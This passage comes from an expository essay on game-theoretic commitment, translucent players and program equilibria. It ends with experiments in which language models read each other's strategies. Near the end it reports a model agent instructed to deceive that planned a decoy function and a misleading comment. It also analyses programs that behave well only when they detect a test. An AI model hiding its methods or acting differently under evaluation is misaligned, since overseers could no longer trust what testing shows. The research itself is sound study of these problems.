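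This is Bagwell's argument applied to a whole population. Conditional cooperators start to heed the warning signs again once their share falls to about 82%, which is also how often Row copies in the mixed equilibrium described earlier when the error rate is 10%. Translucency can therefore support a large majority of conditional cooperators, but they can't make up the whole population if they weigh evidence sensibly.

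In a related objection, Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats *r* as fixed by the surroundings. But if everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on those choices, and someone who expects the others to choose defection has little reason to choose differently.

### Why not just look trustworthy?

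Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls objecting that a self-interested person would do best to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to break any promise when breaking it would benefit them. Such a person would enter all the same agreements as a trustworthy one and keep only the convenient ones. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this. They would sometimes fail to hide their real intentions while negotiating, so on balance they would do better to be trustworthy.

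Gauthier's reply depends on how often imitators fool conditional cooperators. A skilled imitator is a defector with a high *q*. If half the population are conditional cooperators who recognise each other 90% of the time, then with Gauthier's payoffs an imitator who fools them 20% of the time does worse than they do, and one who fools them 40% of the time does better. Imitators and the people trying to spot them both have an incentive to improve, so a ratio that favours honesty now may not last.

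Parfit then granted, for the sake of argument, that people can't deceive each other, but rejected Gauthier's claim that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and to be seen as one. One day, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was sensible for the second to acquire the disposition, but Parfit thinks it would be absurd to call it rational to ignore this threat and die rather than hand over a coconut.

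Someone deciding whether to rely on a promise needs to know whether the other person will keep it, more than whether keeping it would be rational. On this question, Parfit also argues that trustworthiness benefits its owner while she is negotiating, because others are judging her then. By the time she has to perform, they may already have done their part. She would gain if she could lose the disposition just long enough to break a promise quickly and in secret.

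A translucent disposition is therefore a commitment only if its owner can't drop it after others have seen it, which is Schelling's condition of irreversibility. Parfit discusses a case of Schelling's in which the disposition is both visible and irreversible. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber watches him take it and knows what it does, so he can see that threats are now useless. The man can't reverse the effect before the robber leaves. Most people can't give such clear evidence of their honesty.

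### Paying to find honest partners

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*, also assumed that honest people show signs of honesty that others can read imperfectly. He added that reading these signs takes effort. He concluded that honest and dishonest people would coexist, because nobody bothers to check when nearly everyone is honest.

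A simple version with the payoffs used here (not Frank's own numbers) shows why. Suppose an honest person can give up *k* to identify another honest person and pair up with them, for a payoff of 2 − *k*. If she doesn't, she meets someone at random and cooperates, which gives her 3*h* − 1 on average when a share *h* of the population is honest. The two payoffs are equal when *h* is 1 − *k*/3, or 90% if *k* is 0.3.

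If more than 90% are honest, checking isn't worth the cost, so dishonest people find plenty of victims and their numbers grow. If fewer than 90% are honest, honest people check and deal only with each other, which leaves dishonest people with nothing. Either way, the population moves back towards 90% honest. If checking costs more, the population settles at a lower share of honest people, just as a higher inspection fee made Bobble less honest in the earlier example.

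### Preferences that spread when others see them

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, generalised this kind of argument. In their model, random pairs of people play a game. Each person acts on her own preferences, which may differ from the material payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common. Before playing, each person sees the other's preferences with a fixed probability and otherwise learns nothing about them.

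If people always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it. If they never see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium is stable. For outcomes in pure strategies, these conclusions also hold when people see preferences almost always or almost never, except that an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable if there is any chance of observation.

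In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a strict but inefficient equilibrium. Suppose that in a population of defectors a few people cooperate only with those they recognise as sharing their disposition, and that they recognise each other 5% of the time. Against ordinary defectors they defect and get 0, like everyone else. When two of them meet, each has a 5% chance of giving up 1 and a 5% chance of receiving 3, so each expects 0.10. This is more than anyone else gets, so the disposition spreads.

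In Gauthier's model, a rare disposition needs a very high *p*/*q* to survive. In this example it can spread even when almost nobody has it, because nobody ever mistakes a defector for a fellow cooperator, so *q* is zero. If people made that mistake 1% of the time, the disposition would become advantageous only once 12.5% of the population had it. A cue that people rarely notice but nobody can fake is therefore better at getting cooperation started than one that is usually right but sometimes makes a defector look like a cooperator.

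Keeping cooperation going is a separate problem. If everyone cooperates with all but the defectors they recognise, a lone defector does worse than the others as long as they recognise him more than a third of the time. But when there are no defectors, people who cooperate with everyone do just as well as those who look out for defectors, so vigilance can fade.

In Akihiko Matsui's *Information Leakage Forces Cooperation* (1989), two players choose strategies for an infinitely repeated game. With a small probability, one player's whole strategy leaks to the other, who can revise his own before play begins. Matsui found that if this probability is positive but small enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players nearly efficient payoffs.

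One way to see why is to suppose both players plan to defect forever. Either could switch to a plan of defecting unless the other player opens with an unusual series of moves, and in that case cooperating for as long as the other player does. If the plan leaks, the other player makes those moves and both gain; otherwise, nothing changes. The switch can't hurt the player who makes it and might help, so mutual defection can't last. As in the previous example, this depends on the leak being accurate.

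### Players who think their change of mind may show

In these models, other people detect what someone is like or what she has planned. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider a player who worries that others will notice if she changes her mind. In ordinary game theory, a player who considers switching strategies takes the others' choices as fixed. Halpern and Pass let her believe that the others might switch too.

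In an example from Halpern and Pass, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued carries a large penalty, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and word may leak. Suppose a firm believes the other will sue only if it learns that a lawsuit is coming. Then suing is a mistake if the chance of a leak times the penalty exceeds the reward. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, suing is a mistake if the chance of a leak is above 5%. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

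Halpern and Pass assume that everyone is rational, that everyone believes the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, and so on without end. They place no other limit on what a player may believe would follow from her switch. They prove that the strategies consistent with these assumptions are those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best payoff is worse than some other strategy's worst payoff.

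In the prisoner's dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is 2 and the worst from defecting is 0, so the theorem does not rule out cooperation. It does not rule out defection either, so it does not predict cooperation. If a player had a third option that paid 2.5 whatever happened, cooperation would be ruled out. The theorem does not require a player's fear of detection to be realistic.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, turn the idea into a prediction. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. Someone who intends to cooperate thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect in response. Her expected payoffs are then

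Cooperate: β*b* − *c*

Switch to defecting: (1 − α)β*b*

She cooperates if αβ*b* is at least *c*. With the payoffs used so far, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so αβ must be at least 1/3. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of giving herself away, she needs to be at least 67% confident that the other player will cooperate. If the benefit is ten times the cost, 20% confidence is enough. If people's beliefs vary widely, more of them will cooperate as the benefit rises or the cost falls.

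Experiments show this pattern. Capraro and Halpern cite one in which nearly 80% of people cooperated when the benefit was ten times the cost. They add that the standard form of quantal response equilibrium, the theory described earlier in which players are more likely to make mistakes that lose them little, can't explain this result, because it never predicts more than 50% cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Their model also matches findings that cooperation rises with the number of players when people contribute to a common pool and falls with the number of firms when firms compete on price.

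More telling evidence comes from an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% when they didn't. Someone who already knows the other's choice can't affect it by revealing her own intentions, so translucency predicts the drop in cooperation, though it doesn't explain why 10% still cooperated. Pictures of watching eyes make people contribute more and litter less, and Capraro and Halpern suggest this may be because the pictures make people feel more translucent.

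These ideas are hard to apply to laboratory experiments, where subjects are usually anonymous and play through computers, so nobody can read their faces. Capraro and Halpern answer that people carry over beliefs from everyday life into a setting where those beliefs are arguably wrong. Such a mistaken belief could last a long time, since someone who never defects never finds out whether others would have noticed.

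None of this evidence measures α, and Capraro and Halpern say that experimenters still need to check whether people believe themselves to be translucent. They also concede that a rival theory by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts all the same patterns in these games. To separate the two, they point to an experiment in which 25% of people gave up money so that a stranger could gain the same amount. Charness and Rabin's theory predicts that people would keep the money. But Capraro and Halpern can explain the result only by adding that people care about what their social group would think, which is a different reason to fear being seen. Translucency is therefore a plausible explanation of cooperation in one-off games that has not yet been established.

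A later version of the paper, *Translucent Players* (2016), notes that every Nash equilibrium remains possible when players are translucent, but that in the prisoner's dilemma one player still can't cooperate while the other defects. The cooperator would get −1 and could guarantee at least 0 by defecting.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) considers the limiting case of detection, in which players predict each other correctly whatever they do. If one player switched, the other would have foreseen it. Fourny repeatedly eliminates outcomes that give some player less than she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this first removes the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. Cooperating then guarantees 2, so mutual defection is eliminated too, leaving only mutual cooperation. Some games have no such solution, but when one exists, it is unique, and no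 other outcome would make one player better off without hurting another. Fourny adds that the players need only believe in perfect prediction, so someone who thinks others can predict her perfectly will behave honestly even if she is wrong.

### Sending an agent with instructions

People can also commit themselves through someone else's instructions. Schelling observed that a bargainer can send an agent whose orders are hard to change, as long as the other side can see the orders and see that they are fixed. The principal, the person who sends the agent, is then bound by what the agent will do. (A program that acts for its owner is a delegate of the same kind.)

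In *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), Michael Katz studied agents whose contracts the other side can't see. He found that if a contract can give the agent the principal's own incentives, unseen contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as if the principals had played the game themselves. In Bagwell's quantity game, for example, an owner who gives her manager unseen orders gets 4 instead of 5. Katz also found that unseen contracts can still work as commitments when the agent's incentives can't be matched exactly to the principal's, for example because the agent dislikes risk.

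Several papers that cite Bagwell are about delegation. One of them, Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), examines whether a principal can gain from instructions that the other side never sees. In the intermediate case, the other side sees the instructions only sometimes. Suppose Row tells his agent either to copy Column's move or to defect. Column sees the true instructions with probability *v* and otherwise sees nothing.

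| How often Column sees the instructions | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| More than a third of the time | 2 | 2 |

If Column never sees the instructions, Row gains nothing by ordering his agent to copy, and Column defects. If Column sees them more than a third of the time, Row always orders his agent to copy. Ordering him to defect would get Row 3 when Column saw nothing and 0 when Column saw the order, which averages less than the 2 he gets from copying. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because Row could get 2 whenever Column saw an order to copy. At lower probabilities, Row orders his agent to copy a third of the time, and Column sometimes cooperates when he sees nothing.

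Unseen instructions can affect bargaining. Suppose a man offers a woman a share of $100, and she has told her agent the lowest offer to accept. If he expects her minimum to be $60, he offers $60. She then loses nothing by having told her agent to refuse any lower offer, so this is a Nash equilibrium even if he never sees the instruction. But the equilibrium is fragile, because she would do just as well by telling her agent to accept any offer, and better if the man ever offered $50 by mistake.

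A small chance that he sees the instruction fixes this. If he sees it 10% of the time and she lowers her minimum to $50, he will offer only $50 whenever he sees it, and her average will fall to $59, so she now has a positive reason to hold out for $60. She also can't end up with much less than $10, because she could demand $99 and get it whenever he saw the demand. Any split that gives her between about $10 and $99 can still be an equilibrium, so which one they reach depends on what he expects when he sees nothing.

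These gains require accurate sightings. If every report the man receives of her minimum could be false, he ignores the reports in a pure equilibrium, and she loses her guaranteed $10.

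## Programs that read each other's code, with errors

When Row gives an agent fixed instructions, Column can still reply as he likes. If both players instead leave the decision to programs that read each other's code before acting, both replies are fixed in advance and open to inspection. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this arrangement in 2004. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players then get the payoffs of the original game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program.

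Some ordinary commitments have the same structure. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of a seller who promises to match competitors' prices and a contract that binds each party on condition that it binds the other.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least what he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 0, so mutual cooperation qualifies. So does a deal in which Row cooperates half the time and Column always does, which gives Row 2.5 and Column 0.5. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't determine which deal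 the players will reach.

### Three ways to recognise a cooperator

The simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and if a player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 0. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment changes nothing about what the program does.

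Copying errors have the same effect. If the program is 10,000 characters long and transmission garbles one character in a million, about 1% of honest copies fail the test. If two people write the same rule independently, the false alarm rate is 100%. A random error will hardly ever turn a defecting program into a perfect copy, so the missed breach rate is practically zero.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues used proof instead. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which looks circular.

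Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circle. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot is written to cooperate once it finds a proof of P, so the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true. It can therefore prove P, and both programs find that proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives this derivation formally. A real program has to stop searching at some point, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that the programs still cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough.

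Small changes in design can reverse the outcome. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect ends up defecting against its copy, although it sounds friendlier than FairBot. Let P be the statement that the program defects against its copy. Finding a proof of P would make it defect, so by the same argument P is provable and both copies defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied surprises of this kind and concluded that game theorists still understand the outcomes of such games poorly, even when each side sees the other's true procedures in full.

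FairBot's proof concerns what the other program does, so misreading a comment in the code doesn't matter. If FairBot misreads an instruction, though, it may find a valid proof about a different program from the one submitted. More often, FairBot fails because it finds no proof. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. FairBot would defect against such a network even if the network would have cooperated, so here too nearly all the errors are false alarms.

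The third method is to run the other program and see what it does. Two programs that simply simulated each other would never finish, so *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives each program a small probability, ε, of cooperating without running the other.

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
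```

When two of these programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one simulated copy cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 2. With ε at 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average, and a program that always defects gets 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 against one of them. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

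Simulation works even on programs that are too opaque to prove things about, though *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions that simulation can take a long time to run. Simulating programs can also cooperate with programs of a different design. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) proves that a simulating program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium.

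The method can fail with three players because each program has to simulate two others, and if ε is small the simulations multiply faster than they end. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent avoids this but can hide who is to blame. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Player 1 sees Player 2 defect in a simulation and can't tell whether Player 2 started it or was punishing Player 3. They solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which coordinates how deep the simulations go and lets each program look at several earlier steps.

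### Errors that travel up the chain

Reading errors do more damage to simulation than one might expect. Suppose each program in the chain misreads the result of its own simulation with probability *e*, in either direction. A mistaken "defect" near the bottom is then copied upwards like any other result. Two copies cooperate with probability

(ε + (1 − ε)*e*) / (ε + 2(1 − ε)*e*)

| Chance of cooperating outright (ε) | Cooperation with 1% errors | Cooperation with 10% errors | Payoff from always defecting, 1% errors |
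|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 96% | 78% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 99% | 92% | 1.52 |

With ε at 5%, a 1% error rate at each step reduces cooperation by 14%. A more forgiving program has shorter chains and so loses less cooperation, but a defector earns more against it.

Errors also weaken the equilibrium. With ε at 5% and an error rate of 1%, a copy of the program earns 1.72 against it, while a program that always cooperates earns 1.97 because it has no simulation to misread. A player might therefore switch to always cooperating, and the other would then do best to defect. The copy and the program that always cooperates earn the same only when ε is about 66%. Two copies are then in equilibrium again and cooperate 99.5% of the time, but a program that always defects would earn just as much, so the equilibrium depends on players being indifferent, like the mixed equilibria described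 earlier.

### How much misreading cooperation can bear

The methods go wrong in different ways, but a simple model covers any program that reads the other player's code and reports "cooperator" or "defector". Suppose both players submit programs that cooperate when the report is "cooperator" and defect when it is "defector", and that the reports have a false alarm rate of *f* and a missed breach rate of *m*.

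Each conditional cooperator then receives cooperation with probability 1 − *f*, which is worth 3, and also cooperates with probability 1 − *f*, which costs 1. It earns 2(1 − *f*). A program that always defects earns 3*m*. Conditional cooperation is therefore stable against it if

2(1 − *f*) ≥ 3*m*

| False alarm rate | Payoff to each conditional cooperator | Highest missed breach rate at which cooperation is stable |
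|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 67% |
| 10% | 1.80 | 60% |
| 30% | 1.40 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 33% |

At a false alarm rate of 10%, cooperation survives even if the reader mistakes a defector for a cooperator 60% of the time. More generally, if cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, then *m* can be as high as (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*/*b*). When the benefit is ten times the cost and *f* is 10%, that is 81%. (Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Against a program that always defects, a conditional cooperator loses *m* on average by occasionally cooperating by mistake.)

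These limits are harder to meet than they look, because the other player chooses which program to submit. So *m* is the rate for the most convincing defector he can write, not an average over all defecting programs. If he can find an undetectable deviation, a program that defects but looks exactly like a conditional cooperator, then *m* equals 1 − *f*. He earns 3(1 − *f*) instead of 2(1 − *f*), and cooperation fails however small *f* is.

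A program can also cheat partially, for example by cooperating on only 95% of good reports. If the chance of a good report falls in proportion to the cheating, the same inequality determines whether cheating is worthwhile. But if readers overlook any program that defects less than 5% of the time, every program has an incentive to defect just under that often.

### Why the noise does so little harm

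In the earlier version of this game, Column could misread whether Row had committed to copying or defecting, and a 1% error rate removed cooperation from every pure equilibrium. With the same payoffs, if both players submit programs and each program misreads the other 1% of the time, each player can get 1.98 in a pure equilibrium.

Bagwell's follower can ignore a signal that contradicts what he expects, and in a pure equilibrium he does. But a program that defects on a bad report will defect even if its author was certain that the other player would submit a cooperator, because nobody can intervene to dismiss the report as a mistake.

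The reply has to be fixed in advance, and the other player has to be able to read it at least roughly. If Bagwell's follower secretly wrote down his response to each signal before the game began, he would still earn slightly more by writing "always play S" than by writing "obey the signal". The leader would expect this and play C. In the program game, the other program reads the rule and responds to it. With both error rates at 10%, an author who replaces "cooperate on a good report" with "always defect" gains 0.9 by no longer cooperating, but loses 2.4 because the other program now cooperates 10% of the time instead of 90%.

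### When someone can reconsider after reading

Suppose Row's owner can secretly overrule his program once it has read Column's code. Defecting saves him 1 whatever the report says, so he always defects. With *f* at 10%, he gets 2.7 and Column gets −0.9. If Column's author expects this, he submits a program that defects, and both get 0. Perfect reading wouldn't help, because the code that Column's program reads no longer determines what Row does. An owner who can overrule the program therefore has no commitment unless overruling costs him more than the 1 he would save, as with the forfeit in Schelling's house sale. (Even without an override, the other side still has to check that the code on display is the code that runs.)

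A program can also undo its own commitment by weighing the report against what it expected, as Gauthier's conditional cooperators might. If it starts with a 99% probability that the other program is a cooperator, it cooperates even after a bad report, and a program that always defects gets 3 instead of 0.3. To deter defectors, a program has to act on a bad report even when the report is probably wrong. It could be hard to make a language model do this, because it may weigh a warning against all its other information.

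Reconsideration can help if it is part of the code. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) describe two people whose AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first person 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives the first 1 and the second 3, and slot 3 gives each 1. If they don't agree, both get 0. Each person may expect the other to give way, and so submit a program that insists on his own favourite slot. They then never meet, even though both programs read each other's code without error.

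DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program works out what the two default programs would do. If those would clash and both programs contain the same renegotiation rule, both switch to slot 3. The switch can't be used to exploit anyone, because it happens only when both gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs read each other exactly and leave reading errors to later work. In this example an error would do limited harm. If each program independently recognises the other's rule 90% of the time, they meet in slot 3 in 81% of cases. In the rest they get 0, as they would have without renegotiation.

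### Language models as readers

For years, hardly any program could analyse another well enough to use these ideas. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program, and the programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a random string lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so it wasn't relying on descriptive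 names. Models made significantly more mistakes on strategies that used randomness.

If the errors were spread evenly, *f* and *m* would both be about 12%, far below the limit for stable cooperation. But an overall accuracy of 88% doesn't determine either rate. If only a fifth of the strategies ever defected and all the model's mistakes were about those, *m* would be 60%. The strategies also came from a public library. They weren't written to fool a reader, and the models may have seen descriptions of them in training.

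Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other. In each of ten runs, two agents wrote and rewrote their programs over ten stages, and at each stage the programs played ten rounds. Before rewriting, an agent could study its opponent's code from the previous stage, and the programs could read each other's current code. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive where it helped.

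The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. Every type scored highest against the cooperative agents, but exploitation lowered the cooperative agents' scores only moderately. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types in the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game, where agents collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score took over the population.

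These results are weaker evidence about code-reading than the set-up suggests. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which need only the record of earlier moves. That record alone can be enough to sustain cooperation in a ten-round game, so the experiment doesn't test the one-shot case for which Tennenholtz designed program equilibrium.

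In the coin game, one deceptive agent planned to hide that its program simulated the opponent's next move. It intended to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and a comment describing the real method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither (the coding instructions had forbidden comments), and the simulation was visible in the code. The case is therefore evidence that the agent intended to mislead, but not that it succeeded.

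In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without coordinating first. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. So programs don't have to be exact copies to cooperate, but some of the cooperation may have come from the prompt's suggestion to use tit for tat when the analysis was inconclusive.

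Glass used short texts instead of code as strategies. In his game, one player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally with a recipient or takes all of it. A language model reads both players' texts and decides as the dictator's text directs. It may not reconsider on the dictator's behalf. Nine strategies each played dictator against all nine, including itself. Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions and chose to share in 55 of them. The seven strategies whose decisions depended on the recipient shared in 46 of 63 cases, or 73%. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with recipients that would share with it, earned the most, and the strategy that always takes earned the least.

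Glass had two other models repeat the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. The five cases with any disagreement all involved borderline classifications, such as whether a strategy that shares only with "intelligent" recipients counts as reciprocal. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight decisions involving one harmless text, apparently because they misclassified it as a cybersecurity risk, so another model made those decisions.

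Models can agree and still be wrong, since they can share a mistake. Some decisions can be checked, though. Mirror's text requires predicting how each recipient would treat Mirror, and all of Claude Opus 4.6's predictions matched what it decided when the roles were reversed. But the same model made both sets of decisions, so this only tests consistency.

Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which a player gains 3.43 by receiving a share and loses 0.68 by giving one. A strategy therefore loses about five times as much when a dictator wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares with someone by mistake, so its author has a strong reason to write clearly. By the formula above, conditional sharing would stay stable at a false alarm rate of 10% even if defectors passed as cooperators 72% of the time. However, none of the nine texts was written to mislead, and Glass acknowledges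 that strategic misrepresentation would change the mechanism.

Mirror has the same circularity as FairBot. When it meets its copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. No theorem determines which one happens and no ε breaks the loop, so the model reading the text has to choose. In the reasoning that Glass reproduces, Claude Opus 4.6 compared Mirror to tit for tat and concluded that two copies would share. Glass thinks the author of such a text would probably intend this, but he describes it as a disposition of the model, not a property of the strategy. Two players who rely on it therefore also depend on which model reads their strategies.

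Accurate reading can even cause a conflict between cooperators. One of Glass's strategies refuses to share with anyone who is unconditionally generous, because such generosity benefits defectors. Another refuses to share with anyone who would take from the unconditionally generous. Each takes from the other, so each gets 4.11 from their two rounds together instead of the 6.87 it would have got if both had shared. All three models gave the same answer for these two decisions, but they gave different answers for how each of the two strategies should deal with some of the others.

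## Programs that know only something about each other

A program can rarely read all of the other program's code. A company may let others query its model without releasing the weights, or two agents may know only that the same developer trained them both. This partial information can still support cooperation if it changes when the other player submits a less cooperative program.

Duclaux and colleagues model partial information with a "transparency map". The players choose from a fixed list of programs. The map assigns to each program a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the whole list, and the other player's program receives that belief instead of the code. If Row submits a conditional cooperator, for example, Column's program might receive a belief that puts 60% on the conditional cooperator, 25% on a program that always cooperates, and 15% on one that always defects.

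Bagwell's signal is subject to chance, but here the same program always produces the same belief. Column's program therefore goes wrong only when different programs produce beliefs that are too similar.

To turn its belief into an action, Column's program works out how it would treat each program on the list if it knew it faced that program. It then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call caution. In the example the total is 0.85, so the program cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9.

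Under this rule, FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will, is no longer safe from defectors. It can prove things about each program on the list, but it has only a belief about which one it faces. If a defector produced the belief in the example, a FairBot with a caution of 0.8 would cooperate with that defector.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues say that Row has undetectable deviations if he can always change what his program does without changing the belief that Column's program receives. More exactly, whatever program Row starts with, whatever belief it receives, and whatever action he wants, the list contains another program that takes that action and looks the same to Column's program. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria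 of the original game.

If Row's action in a pure equilibrium of the program game were not his best reply to Column's, Row could switch to a program that looks the same but plays the best reply. Column's program would receive the same belief and take the same action, so Row would gain, which contradicts equilibrium. The same argument applies to Column, so each player's action must be a best reply to the other's. Conversely, the actions in any pure equilibrium of the original game can also be played in an equilibrium of the program game, because the players can submit programs that ignore their beliefs and always take those actions.

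In the prisoner's dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation. If only Row has them, the first half of the proof still applies to him, so he defects, and Column's best reply is to defect too.

Black-box testing is a practical example. If Column sees only how Row's program behaves in a set of test situations, Row can submit a program that cooperates in those situations and defects in all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program can't tell the real interaction from a test, and they connect the problem to AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated. Alice's sandbox test of the AI assistant worked because the assistant couldn't tell the test from the real interaction.

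Many deviations are detected only some of the time. Since cooperation here gives the other player three times what the cooperator gives up, a deviation that makes Row cooperate less often benefits Row unless it also reduces Column's cooperation by at least a third as much.

Suppose Row's program correctly identifies half of all real interactions, misclassifies 1% of tests as real, and defects whenever it classifies an interaction as real. Column tests the program and cooperates only if it never defects in a test. Row's cooperation falls by 50 percentage points, so Column's must fall by at least 16.7 points to deter Row from cheating. With 18 tests, the program fails at least one 16.5% of the time, so Row still gains slightly by cheating. With 19 tests, it fails at least one 17.4% of the time, which is enough to deter Row. If the program never misclassified a test, it would pass all of them,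 so no number of tests would deter Row.

### A threshold for cooperation among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much transparency cooperation needs, using eight programs and the same payoffs as here. One program always cooperates and another always defects. A third is a FairBot that stops searching at a fixed proof length, and a fourth is its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. TitForTatBot is among the other four. They worked out how each pair would play, found all the equilibria, and simulated the replicator dynamic from 1,000 random starting populations.

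When programs could identify each other exactly, the equilibria fell into three groups, in which both players always cooperated, never cooperated, or cooperated 11 times in 18. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation.

Every fully cooperative equilibrium in this list contains some FairBots, because something has to punish defectors. If two thirds of a population always cooperate and one third are FairBots, a program that always defects gets 3 from the first group and 0 from the second, so it averages 2, the same as every other program. With any fewer FairBots in that mixture, it would average more than 2 and do better than the others.

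The researchers used two kinds of map to model partial transparency. Behavioural maps produce beliefs that favour programs that act like the real one against most opponents, and syntactic maps favour programs with similar code. To compare the maps, the researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the map removes on average. If eight programs are equally likely, learning which half of the list contains the opponent gives a transparency of 1/3, and narrowing it down to two programs gives 2/3.

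Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural maps and 0.07 for syntactic ones. With a caution of 1, which requires certainty, programs cooperated only at full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

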